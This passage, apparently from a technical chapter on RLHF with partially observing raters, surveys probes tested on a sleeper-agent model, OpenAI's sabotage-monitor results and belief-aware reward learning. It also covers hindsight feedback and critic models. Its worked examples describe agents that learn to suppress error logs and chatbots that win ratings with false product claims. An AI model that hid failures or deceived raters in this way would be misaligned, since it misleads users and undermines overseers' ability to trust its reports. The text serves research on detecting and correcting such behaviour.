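The probe's AUROC was 99.3 percent, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen bad output higher than a randomly chosen good one. Random scoring would give 50 percent.

Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on a model they had trained with ordinary RLHF. To improve it, they replaced the fixed direction with a small neural network, then searched over layers, learning-rate schedules and ways of preventing overfitting. The method still worked well on the sleeper agent, but on their own model even the best setting did little better than guessing. Reporting the best of many settings tends to make a method look better than it is, so an unlucky choice among the settings they tried can't explain the failure.

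The two models probably go wrong in different ways. A sleeper agent behaves normally until the trigger appears, so the probe may be detecting the switch between two modes rather than the flaw in the program. A model trained with ordinary RLHF has no such switch and may write a wrong program simply because it can't solve the problem, in which case its activations may contain no sign of the error.

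The model might also represent the error in a way that this probe couldn't detect. The experiment can't separate these explanations. One further test would be to train a probe on ordinary programs that a full set of tests has marked right or wrong, then try it on programs for new problems. Success would show that the activations contain usable information about errors, but failure would be inconclusive because a better probe might still succeed.

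Faults in the training code also complicate the result. The policy could only guess on many of the reading questions, so a probe would have found no knowledge of the right answer. The result is therefore good evidence that success on a planted fault may not carry over to ordinary errors, but it doesn't show that probes can't detect ordinary errors. It also comes from one family of methods applied to small models.

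Probes are most promising when the policy has information that the rater lacks. They are much less useful when the policy is also wrong, or when annotators have trained it to state things it has no information about and it has no internal sign of doubt. The labels also matter, because a probe trained on verdicts that raters gave under their usual view of the input will learn to detect outputs that look wrong to raters, and will probably miss the errors that raters miss.

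### When nobody has the full view

For some outputs, such as a long proof in a new area of mathematics, there may be no available person or model that can judge every part reliably. Checking a few examples more closely may not help because, as Wen and colleagues point out, a convincing error can mislead developers who spot-check outputs as easily as it misleads the raters.

A developer can test whether raters' fullest available view is still too narrow by giving them more time and checking whether approval keeps falling. Suppose raters approve 700 outputs after three minutes each, 620 of them after half an hour and 560 after three hours. Approval is still falling, so some of the remaining 560 are probably wrong too. If approval levels off, the raters may have found every error, or they may lack the competence to find the rest.

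Another option is to plant known errors and count how many the raters catch. This only tests whether raters catch errors that someone thought to plant, which may be easier to find than the ones training produces.

OpenAI's tests of the monitor in the GPT-5.5 card give some idea of the difference between detecting expected and unforeseen problems. The monitor caught 100 percent of the cases in one set of sabotage tests and 99.1 percent in another. It also caught 97.6 percent of severe cases in 21 real transcripts, though OpenAI had already identified these transcripts as severe. To imitate an unforeseen problem, OpenAI then removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions and reran it on cases of that kind. The monitor still flagged 95 percent of the severe cases as at least moderate, but rated fewer than half of them severe, the level that human reviewers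 mainly examine.

Comparing the lists of two independent reviewers can help estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 60 real errors, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, so their 50 are probably about half of all the errors, for a total of about 100. Together they found 80, leaving about 20 that neither noticed. This calculation assumes that an error one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other to find. If there are another 40 errors that neither reviewer can see, their lists don't change, so the estimate is still 100.

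## Correcting by modelling what the rater believes

A developer who knows what a rater thinks happened can apply the rater's feedback to that instead of to what actually happened. Lang and Forré illustrate this with the robot hand that hovered in front of a ball. A rater who approves the clip believes the hand is holding the ball, so the approval is evidence that grasping is valuable, not that hovering is. Standard RLHF rewards the hovering, while a learner with a model of the rater's belief would reward grasping, even though the hand in the clip never grasps the ball.

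This approach doesn't change the raters or what they see, so it is attractive when showing them more would be expensive or impossible. But the developer needs a description of the rater's beliefs, and even a perfect description isn't always enough to work out what the rater wants.

### Fitting returns through the rater's beliefs

Lang and colleagues show that belief-aware training needs only a small change to standard RLHF. The learner proposes a reward for each state and adds these up to get the return G(s) of each sequence of states s. For each observation o, it uses the rater's beliefs, B, to compute the return the rater would expect, (B·G)(o). It predicts the rater's choices from these expected returns and adjusts the rewards until the predictions match the actual choices. The policy then trains on G rather than on the rater's expected return.

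Suppose a rater sees the hand in front of the ball, is 90 percent sure that it is grasping the ball rather than hovering, and values this picture at 9 points more than one of an empty hand. Standard RLHF would assign 9 points to both the grasp and the hover. The belief-aware learner instead solves for returns that satisfy 0.9 × grasp + 0.1 × hover = 9. If clips from another angle show that the rater values a hover at 0, the grasp must be worth 10.

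Without those other clips, the equation has many solutions, and the learner can't tell which is right.

### What the feedback leaves open

Suppose two kinds of success look identical to a rater, who thinks they are equally likely and expects a return of 6. Their returns could be 6 and 6, 10 and 2, or 0 and 12, since each pair averages 6. We can't find the correct pair by collecting more comparisons, because the rater always judges the two kinds together.

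A theorem by Lang and colleagues describes everything that feedback leaves open in this way. If the developer knows B and β, another return function G̃ predicts exactly the same choices as the true one if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ lies in ker B ∩ im Γ.

Here c is a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. The kernel of B, written ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the rater's belief, whatever the rater observes. Adding 4 to one kind of success and subtracting 4 from the other is such a change. Γ adds up state rewards into returns, and its image, im Γ, contains every return function that state rewards can produce. The ambiguity is the overlap of ker B and im Γ. If it contains only zero, unlimited comparisons determine the return function up to a constant, just as they would if the rater saw everything.

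The proof uses the fact that each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in expected return, so two return functions that predict the same choices have expected returns that differ only by a constant. Subtracting that constant from the difference between the two return functions leaves a remainder that averages to zero for every observation and therefore lies in ker B. The remainder also lies in im Γ, because both return functions are sums of state rewards.

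If observations are deterministic and two different runs produce the same observations, ker B contains nonzero elements. Whether the feedback still determines the rewards then depends on im Γ, that is, on how the rewards of different runs constrain one another.

### Why one installation example has a solution

In the NumPy example, a log that doesn't mention NumPy could mean a quiet success or a skipped installation. The rater's score for this log mixes the values of the two, but the learner can work out the value of skipping from other runs. In some, the agent tries to install NumPy before Python and visibly fails. Comparing these with runs in which it does nothing shows that a visible failure lowers the score by 1 point. Measured from the point where Python is installed, a visible failure scores −1, so skipping NumPy must be worth 0. If the rater's trust is 0.9 and they value the silent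 log at 4.5, a quiet success must be worth 5.

The same reasoning fails in the CUDA example because doing nothing also produces an ambiguous log. An empty log could hide an early attempt that failed with its errors suppressed, so the learner has no unambiguous run to start from. With a suspicion of 0.5, the rater values a silent log after the driver installation at −2. The true returns are 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure, but −2 for both fits the rater's feedback equally well if the returns for runs without drivers change to match. Standard RLHF learns these same returns, so even with a correct belief model the learner can't rule out the original mistake.

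Lang and colleagues point out another gap in the same example. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the feedback determines only the average value of the two kinds of success. Suppose the installation works half the time and suppressing errors makes a failure 1 point worse. Honest logging is then better by only half a point on average. If the rater thinks both kinds of success are equally likely, the learner can overvalue success with suppression and undervalue success without it by the same amount, leaving the average unchanged. It will prefer suppressing errors once that amount exceeds half a point.

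They tested belief-aware training on four settings of these examples, with the cost of concealment or verbose output set to 1:

| Example | Chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF | Belief-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.5 | Suspicion 0.5 | Suppresses errors | Suppresses errors |
| CUDA | 0.1 | Suspicion 0.9 | Tries CUDA, logs errors | Stops after the drivers (best) |
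| NumPy | 0.5 | Trust 0.9 | Skips NumPy | Default logging (best) |
| NumPy | 0.5 | Trust 0.1 | Verbose logging | Default logging (best) |

Belief-aware training found the best policy in three of the four cases, and standard RLHF in none. But the theory guarantees only the two NumPy results. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second CUDA case to luck, since the feedback there also fits return functions under which worse policies are optimal. All ten training runs gave the same result, so "luck" probably means that the training procedure happened to favour a harmless solution. That case also left more room for error, because stopping after installing the drivers is 3.5 points better than also trying CUDA with honest logging. In the case where belief-aware training failed, honest logging beats suppressing errors by only half a point.

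The conditions were ideal because a simulated rater supplied exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of runs and the learner received the rater's exact beliefs.

Belief-aware training isn't automatically safer than ignoring the rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does. They suggest looking for learning methods that select safe return functions from those that fit, or that act cautiously when several fit.

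### Noisy observations and slightly wrong beliefs

Noise can be easier to correct than missing information. Suppose a run is worth either 10 or 0, with equal probability, and the rater gets a signal that correctly identifies it 80 percent of the time. The rater values the good signal at 8 and the bad one at 2. A learner that knows how reliable the signal is has two equations for two unknowns:

0.8x + 0.2y = 8 and 0.2x + 0.8y = 2.

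The only solution is x = 10 and y = 0. If both runs had produced the same picture, the rater would have valued it at 5, and the learner would have had only one equation.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the observations are noisy versions of the events, that the noise is invertible, and that the rater updates by Bayes' rule without ruling out any possible course of events in advance. The rater's choices then determine the returns, even if the learner knows only how likely each signal was and not which one the rater received on each occasion.

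This correction requires an estimate of how far the rater trusts the signal, and an error in that estimate matters more when the rater's trust is low. If the rater thinks the signal is 95 percent reliable, they value the two signals 9 points apart. A developer who assumes 90 percent will infer that the runs differ by 11.25 points instead of 10. If the rater thinks the signal is 60 percent reliable, they value the signals 2 points apart, and a developer who assumes 55 percent will infer a difference of 20 points. Both assumptions are off by 5 percentage points, but the second would lead the trained agent to give up 15 points for something worth 10.

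This is one of the main objections to modelling raters, and Lang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a wrong model of how people choose can lead to wrong rewards. Their reply is a robustness theorem. It requires that the correct belief model leaves no ambiguity and that the error in the assumed beliefs, of size ρ, is small enough. If the learner then picks the return function that comes closest to the rater's expected returns,

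‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × XY(12XY² + 1).

The double bars denote the overall size of a return function. Y measures how much B can magnify a return function from im Γ. X is the size of (BᵀB)⁻¹, also restricted to im Γ, and it is large when the rater's beliefs nearly hide some difference in return. The same expression is an upper bound on the error in any policy's value.

In the signal example, Y is 1 and the error ρ is 0.1 in both cases. X is about 1.2 when the rater thinks the signal is 95 percent reliable and 25 when they think it is 60 percent reliable. The theorem applies to errors up to about 0.19 in the first case but only about 0.01 in the second, so it doesn't cover the second case, where the inferred difference doubled. Even in the first case, it permits an error nearly twice the size of G. The theorem therefore shows that the damage disappears as the belief model improves, but it gives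 little guidance about how accurate a practical model must be.

### Beliefs about features

Nobody could write down B for a realistic task. An agent that takes 20 steps with 10 options at each has 10²⁰ possible courses of action. The feature-based beliefs that Lang and Forré propose don't require a probability for each one. Let v_i be the value the rater places on feature i, λ_i(s) the strength of that feature in the actual events s, and ε_i(o) its strength as the rater believes it to be after observing o. Then

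true return: G(s) = the sum over i of λ_i(s) × v_i

rater's score: (score of o) = the sum over i of ε_i(o) × v_i.

A learner that knows λ and ε can work out the values v_i from the rater's scores, then use those values to score what really happened. The main analysis assumes raters can report scores directly, and an appendix extends it to choices between observations.

One of their examples concerns a child, Alice, who rates stories. The developer knows that children care about four features, and how strongly each is present in the four stories Alice hears:

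| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Only one set of values fits: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for a non-linear plot, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. Four scores are enough to predict how much Alice would like any story made of these features. If the developer also knew that children always value scariness and moral lessons in equal and opposite amounts, three scores would be enough.

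Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if, given that model, feedback determines the return of every possible course of events. This holds whenever every true feature list can be written as a weighted sum of believed feature lists.

In their example of an incomplete model, a programmer reviews code. Only one program has a security vulnerability, and the reviewer misses it. Because the reviewer believes that none of the programs has a vulnerability, the feedback is consistent with them assigning any value to vulnerabilities, including a large positive one. The problem disappears if the reviewer also judges a program whose vulnerability they do notice.

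Suppose a working program earns 1 point and a vulnerability subtracts 5. A reviewer scores two working programs that each have the same kind of vulnerability, missing it in the first, which gets 1, and noticing it in the second, which gets −4. A learner that is told which vulnerability the reviewer missed infers the correct penalty of 5 and can lower the first program's score to −4. A learner designed on the assumption that the reviewer noticed both would have two different scores for the same features. If it fitted them by least squares, it would estimate a penalty of only 2.5.

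So the correction doesn't require raters to judge every case correctly. But they must recognise each important feature in at least one case, and the developer must know in which cases they missed it. The correction can't account for a kind of vulnerability that no reviewer ever recognises.

### Covering beliefs that nobody can list

The developer usually doesn't know which features a rater thinks in. Lang and Forré show that the developer doesn't have to identify them and can instead use a belief model that covers the rater's. One belief model covers another if, for any values in the second, some values in the first produce the same true returns and the same feedback. If the covering model is also complete, any values in it that reproduce the rater's feedback will give the correct returns.

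Suppose a rater judges a robot arm by how comfortable its movement is, and comfort equals twice the arm's slowness plus its distance from the person. If the rater values each unit of comfort at 3, a model with slowness and distance as features can represent this with a weight of 6 on slowness and 3 on distance. This is a linear translation from the model's features into the rater's.

The same translation also has to work for beliefs. If the model describes the rater as believing that slowness and distance are both 1, the translation gives a believed comfort of 3. If the rater instead believes that comfort is 1, perhaps because a camera angle makes the arm look too close, the translation fails and Lang and Forré's guarantee no longer applies. The model could then misinterpret the feedback even if it describes every movement correctly.

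The drawback of a covering model is that it leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. For example, if the covering model includes the arm's colour as a feature and every clip shows a red arm, we can't rule out from the feedback that the rater dislikes blue arms.

Lang and Forré propose building covering models from foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Adapted versions would supply features of what happened and of what the rater believes happened, and a learner would fit the rater's scores by ordinary supervised training. They hope this could work because of research with sparse autoencoders, which linearly translate a language model's internal activations into features people can interpret. If people's concepts are linear combinations of what a foundation model represents, the model's representation could cover those concepts.

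They present this as a preliminary proposal, and it faces at least two difficulties. A representation with 4,000 independent dimensions would need feedback on at least 4,000 observations to be complete, unless the developer could rule out some values in advance. The model must also represent the rater's mistakes. A foundation model may recognise a flaw in a proof, but the correction also depends on whether it can tell that this particular rater would miss it.

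### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Even raters who see an entire clip may have to guess what the agent would do next. Suppose a car scores 10 points for reaching its destination by a cliff road, 6 for taking a detour, and −100 for falling off the cliff. A rater who thinks the car has a 1 percent chance of falling values the cliff road at 8.9 and prefers it. If the trained car falls 10 percent of the time, the cliff road is worth −1, and the rater has preferred the worse route because they overestimated how well the car drives.

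Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, build such beliefs into the choice formula:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(β × (A_belief(a) − A_belief(b))).

A_belief(a) is the sum of the advantages of the actions in clip a, with later ones discounted. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average action in that situation, assuming the agent continues with the skill the rater believes it has.

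Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the one that leads to the best policy after training on the available comparisons. With unlimited error-free comparisons and an agent that can learn any policy, raters should assume perfect play. If the agent has limits, they should judge actions by what it can achieve. For a simplified setting with single-action clips and noise-free choices, the researchers prove that the lost return is at most δ/(1 − γ), where δ is the largest gap between the rater's belief about an action's value and the ideal one. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 2, this bound is 20. A tighter bound weights each gap by how often the agent reaches the situation where it occurs. If the agent spends 1 percent of its discounted time in that situation, a single gap of 2 reduces the return by at most 0.2.

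They then simulated an agent on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent acted at random a certain share of the time, and a simulated rater assumed some share when comparing its runs. The trained agents earned these average returns:

| Rater assumes | Agent never acts randomly | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random actions | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
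| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns, though the lead at 30 percent is within the margin of error. Overrating the agent did less harm in this grid than underrating it. Treating an agent that acted randomly half the time as perfect lowered the result by about 1.1 points, while underrating a perfect agent lowered it by at least 4.4. A harsher penalty for falling could change that.

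Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people's preferences depend on such beliefs, using a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, one car saved time with a manoeuvre that would be dangerous if done badly, such as overtaking, and the other drove more cautiously.

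After attention checks, the analysis included 46 people per group. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each of these two groups, the person who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious one. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

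Participants also wrote down which skills the car should learn, and GPT-4 rated these comments for safety. The ratings were lower after the crash video, which suggests that it changed beliefs about the car. The video may also have made people more nervous about driving in general, which would produce the same preferences. The analysis kept only answers given with extremely high confidence. Participants reported their confidence after watching the videos, so this filter could have affected the groups differently. The study shows that beliefs can change preferences, but the researchers didn't train a car on the answers, so they didn't test whether correcting for beliefs produces a better driver.

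Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about known limitations and regularly showing them clips of how the current policy behaves. The clips have to be representative, because showing only successes could push raters towards riskier choices, and the labels would then reflect which clips the developer selected.

### When raters hold different beliefs

Belief models must also account for raters who interpret the same evidence differently. Two raters might both value stopping after the driver installation at 1 and a hidden CUDA failure at −5. If one thinks a silent log has a 0.2 probability of hiding a failure, she scores it at −0.2, while another who puts the probability at 0.8 scores it at −3.8. A developer who assumed a probability of 0.5 for both would wrongly conclude that they value the outcomes differently.

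If the developer knows each rater's suspicion, however, the disagreement is useful. Writing x for the value of stopping and y for that of a hidden failure, the scores give

0.8x + 0.2y = −0.2 and 0.2x + 0.8y = −3.8,

and the only solution is the correct one. An openly logged failure, which both raters value at −4, puts their scores on the same scale. A single rater could never have resolved this ambiguity, because one suspicion provides only one equation. The method depends on the raters sharing the same values, and it breaks down if the developer has their beliefs wrong.

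Developers can't observe raters' beliefs directly, though. Lang and colleagues suggest learning a model of those beliefs, and a developer could also ask raters how likely they think a hidden failure is. Their answers might not match the beliefs that drive their choices, particularly if they choose in a few seconds and work out a probability only when asked. The developer would also need to ask again as the policy changes.

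### Separating values from mistakes

A rater's beliefs and values can't both be learned from the same choices alone, because different combinations of them can produce the same choices. A rater who scores a silent log at −2 might have a suspicion of 0.5 and value a hidden failure at −5, or have a suspicion of 0.25 and value it at −11. No number of comparisons between logs can distinguish a trusting rater who strongly dislikes hidden failures from a suspicious one who dislikes them less. Lang and colleagues cite Mindermann and Armstrong's *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) for the general point that a learner can't infer both people's values and the way they choose without further assumptions.

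Adding features doesn't avoid this. Lang and Forré note that a model with a single feature, goodness, can fit any rater. The model describes how much goodness each run contains and how much the rater believes it contains. But a developer who could specify the actual amount would already know the true return and wouldn't need the feedback. A belief model is useful only if developers can work out its contents more easily than the rater's values.

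A developer can sometimes work out both what raters value and what they believe. The learner in the maze experiment by Rane and colleagues could infer a walker's preferences and construal together because it considered only two possible construals. In the installation example, a developer could let raters inspect the machine itself for a sample of runs. If they then value a hidden failure at −5 and stopping at 1, their score of −2 for a silent log implies that they assign a probability of 0.5 to a hidden failure. The developer can apply that figure to runs that nobody inspected, assuming raters are equally suspicious there. If no available rater can check a proof, the developer cannot collect such a sample and has to justify the belief model some other way.

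## Correcting by changing what the rater sees

If developers show raters more of what happened, they can train on the new verdicts without having to work out what raters believed under the old view. The white lines in the robot hand experiment worked this way. But sometimes the extra information has to come from a simulation, a critic or the policy itself, and then it's only as reliable as its source. Even accurate information can occasionally lead someone to a worse decision.

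### Ratings before and after a purchase

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers. The chatbot receives a table listing the price and eight features of each of three products. The shopper can't see the features and has to ask about them. Each shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and some also want the lowest price.

True utility is 0 if the shopper buys nothing and −1 if they buy a product that doesn't meet the requirement. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first is worth 1 and buying the second about 0.77.

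The chatbots were versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper. It talked to chatbots from two stores, decided what to buy and chose the store with the better service. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and kept 1,200 scenarios for testing. In the standard version, the simulated shopper compared the stores right after the conversations. In the hindsight version, it received a simulated outcome before comparing them, such as whether the television it bought really had 8K resolution.

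| Training of Llama-2-7B | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Separate reward model, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of shoppers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Hindsight feedback made true utility positive, and satisfaction matched what shoppers had received much more closely. The effects were in the same direction for Llama-3-8B and for chatbots that recommended restaurants or online courses.

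### Foresight and hindsight

Write z for the shopper's state of mind after the conversation and s for the facts about the products. EU(s, z) is the utility to expect when a shopper in that state of mind acts on those facts. The two kinds of feedback then estimate

foresight value = the sum, over every possible s, of b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

hindsight value = the sum, over every possible s, of P_W(s) × EU(s, z).

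Here b is the shopper's belief and P_W is the simulator's. The conversation influences what the shopper buys in both formulas, because both contain EU(s, z). It also influences the estimate of what the purchase will be like, but only in the first formula.

Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution. An honest chatbot admits this, and the shopper leaves with a utility of 0. Another chatbot claims that the cheapest one has 8K, and the shopper is 90 percent convinced. The foresight value of buying it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the hindsight value is −1 if the simulator is accurate. With β = 1 in the usual choice formula, the shopper prefers the dishonest store 69 percent of the time before learning the outcome and 27 percent of the time afterwards.

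Some consequences take longer to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees N further steps of what really happens, the difference in return behind their choice is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards. With γ = 0.9 and rewards that differ by at most 1, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 after 20 steps and about 0.05 after 50.

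### Real shoppers

Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online and gave each one of ten shopping scenarios. Half used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could return the product, and a return counted as regret.

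| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The differences in second rating, utility and regret are far too large to be due to chance. The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who surveyed customers only at the end of the conversation would have seen no reason to prefer either chatbot. However, the study simplifies shopping, since the researchers assigned the requirements and saved the chatbots' replies in advance.

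The effects also extended beyond shopping. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, a test of whether models recognise made-up content, Llama-3-8B scored 57 percent before this training, 50 percent after training on immediate feedback and 58 percent after training with hindsight. Its average scores on the hallucination tests in the TrustLLM benchmark were 44, 43 and 50 percent, in the same order. The model refused 62 percent of requests for private information before training, 58 percent after training on immediate feedback and 71 percent after training with hindsight. These scores are reported without margins of error, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

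### When the simulation is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator is still useful if its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper. To test this, they replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the small model they were training as the chatbot. True utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, which was still far better than the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

Random errors do limited harm. Suppose the simulator wrongly reports a useless television as suitable with probability e, whatever the chatbot claimed. Falsely recommending the television then earns 2e − 1 on average, so honesty, which earns 0, is the better policy as long as the simulator is wrong less than half the time.

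Systematic errors are worse because the chatbot can make them matter more often by influencing which product the shopper buys. If the simulator assumes that every television over $1,500 has 8K resolution, a chatbot can get higher ratings by steering shoppers towards expensive televisions without it. The developer also has to keep the conversation out of the simulator's input, or the chatbot's false claims could end up in the simulated outcome.

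The shopping task is easy to simulate because the product table shows whether a television has 8K resolution, but no such table exists for the effects of medical or career advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

An accurate outcome can also omit information the rater needs. In one test, a shopper wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with hindsight claimed that only the $950 one did. The shopper bought it, for a utility of 0.81. Finding that the racks adjust would not tell the shopper that there was a cheaper option. Liang and colleagues attribute this failure to the limited hindsight used in training, which left out the products the shopper hadn't bought. They also tested a version that revealed everything, which aligned satisfaction with utility.

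The main evaluator was itself a model, so Liang and colleagues compared its judgements with people's by having 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The model preferred the same store as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95 percent of the time. But ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 74 percent. The scenarios also came from the original training data, and a chatbot trained to score well with the model might learn to produce replies that the model rates more highly than people do.

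### Showing raters hidden quantities

Raters may also lack a quantity that a computer can calculate but a video doesn't show. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) studies this with clips of a delivery van on a grid. In one illustration, the van loses 1 point per move and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination.

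People can judge a clip of the van in at least two ways. One is by partial return, the total score within the clip. Another is by regret, how much the van's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. Suppose the destination is 10 moves away. In one clip, the van makes three moves in the wrong direction and collects two coins. In the other, it makes three moves towards the destination and collects none.

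| | Towards the coins | Towards the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −3 |
| Best total still possible | 36 | 40 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

With β = 1, a rater who judges by partial return prefers the coin clip 88 percent of the time, while one who judges by regret prefers the other clip 98 percent of the time. Most RLHF methods assume that raters use partial return. Someone who fits a reward model to the second rater's choices under that assumption could conclude that the rater dislikes coins.

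Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants the scoring rules and then asked them to compare clips. They showed 39 people each clip's partial return and 43 people its regret, while a control group of 42 saw neither. They didn't tell anyone to use the numbers, but both displays shifted people's choices towards the displayed quantity (p < 0.01). Reward functions learned from these choices also led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the control group's choices. For partial return, this advantage disappeared only with the largest datasets.

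Calculating either number requires the true reward function, and a developer who had that wouldn't need the feedback. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore present the display as a proof of concept. But developers can display some hidden quantities without knowing how much raters value them. In the 2017 robot experiments, for instance, the researchers could have printed the torque beside each clip instead of removing it from the task. However, raters may assume a number matters because it is on the screen. If the number is the developer's estimate of quality, raters may copy it, including its mistakes.

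Two other interventions don't need the true reward when raters give their labels. Training people to judge by either partial return or regret shifted their choices (p < 0.01 for both, with ten people per group). But rewards learned from the partial-return group led to worse driving than rewards learned from untrained people, so getting raters to fit the assumed formula doesn't guarantee a better reward. Changing the question to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" had a small effect in the intended direction, while asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect.

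### Critiques written by a model

A critic model can help raters who can see the whole output but don't have time to check all of it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a language model to point out flaws in summaries. Labellers then looked for flaws in summaries of passages between 2,048 and 3,840 tokens long, reading only as much as they needed. When assisted, they saw eight of the model's critiques.

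Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to notice. Labellers found it 45 percent of the time with help and 27 percent without. The help could also have led them to accept false criticisms, so the writers checked the criticisms labellers reported and judged 71 percent valid with help and 73 percent without. On summaries written by a model, help raised the share in which labellers found a flaw from 54 to 78 percent and lowered the average quality rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

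Labellers with help still missed more than half of the planted flaws. Saunders and colleagues also found that their models could recognise some summaries as flawed without being able to explain the flaw, and this gap wasn't clearly smaller in larger models. So a critic may fail to mention a problem even when it has some internal sign of one.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and recorded what they had changed. They then compared critiques of the altered programs and could tell whether each one had found the inserted bug. Without those records, raters might have had as much difficulty judging the critiques as judging the code, and the critic might have learned to write convincing criticism of problems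 that didn't exist.

CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than experienced contractors, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless.

CriticGPT also invents bugs. McAleese and colleagues choose between candidate critiques by taking each one's score from a reward model and adding a bonus for every passage it highlights. A larger bonus produces longer, more thorough critiques, which are also more likely to contain invented problems. Contractors who worked with the critic and could delete its comments caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

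False alarms matter because a rater who believes one rejects a good program. Suppose 600 of 1,000 programs work, and the critic helps raters catch 100 more of the 400 faulty ones. If its false alarms also lead raters to reject 5 percent of the working programs, they make 70 fewer mistakes overall, but at 20 percent they make 20 more. Raters can often catch false alarms by checking the line the critic points to, which is usually easier than finding a bug themselves.

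### A few full inspections among many quick ones

Sometimes reviewers could get a fuller view of a run, but doing so every time would take too long. A reviewer could log in to a machine to check whether CUDA works, but this might take 20 minutes, compared with one minute to read the log. The developer could have reviewers inspect the machine for a random fraction q of runs and judge the rest from their logs.

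In the earlier CUDA example, a failure costs 5 points if it shows in the log. A hidden failure costs 6, but looks like a cost of 3 to a rater with a suspicion of 0.5. With random inspections, its average apparent cost becomes

6q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 3q.

Honest logging looks better only when this is more than 5, so reviewers would have to inspect over two thirds of the runs. A mix of labels with only a few inspections would not remove the incentive to hide errors.

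The developer can make do with fewer inspections by adding a penalty, F, whenever one uncovers a hidden failure. Hiding errors then stops paying when

F > 2/q − 3.

If reviewers inspect 5 percent of runs, the penalty F has to be more than 37. But with a penalty this large, an honest agent would lose more than 43 points if a reviewer wrongly accused it of hiding a failure, and it might learn to avoid installations that are hard to inspect.

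These calculations also require a reward model that receives the inspection results, because it can't distinguish a hidden failure from an honest stop using only the log.

Reviewers can also inspect the outputs where a fuller view is most likely to change the verdict. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the full view reversed 180 of 700 approvals but only 30 of 300 rejections. Inspecting 500 outputs chosen at random from the full set would uncover about 90 mistaken approvals, compared with about 129 if all 500 were chosen at random from the approved outputs. The developer then has to correct for the uneven sampling when estimating how common such mistakes are. Requiring the agent to prove every success would save reviewers time, but it could bring back overjustification.

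### Asking the model what happened

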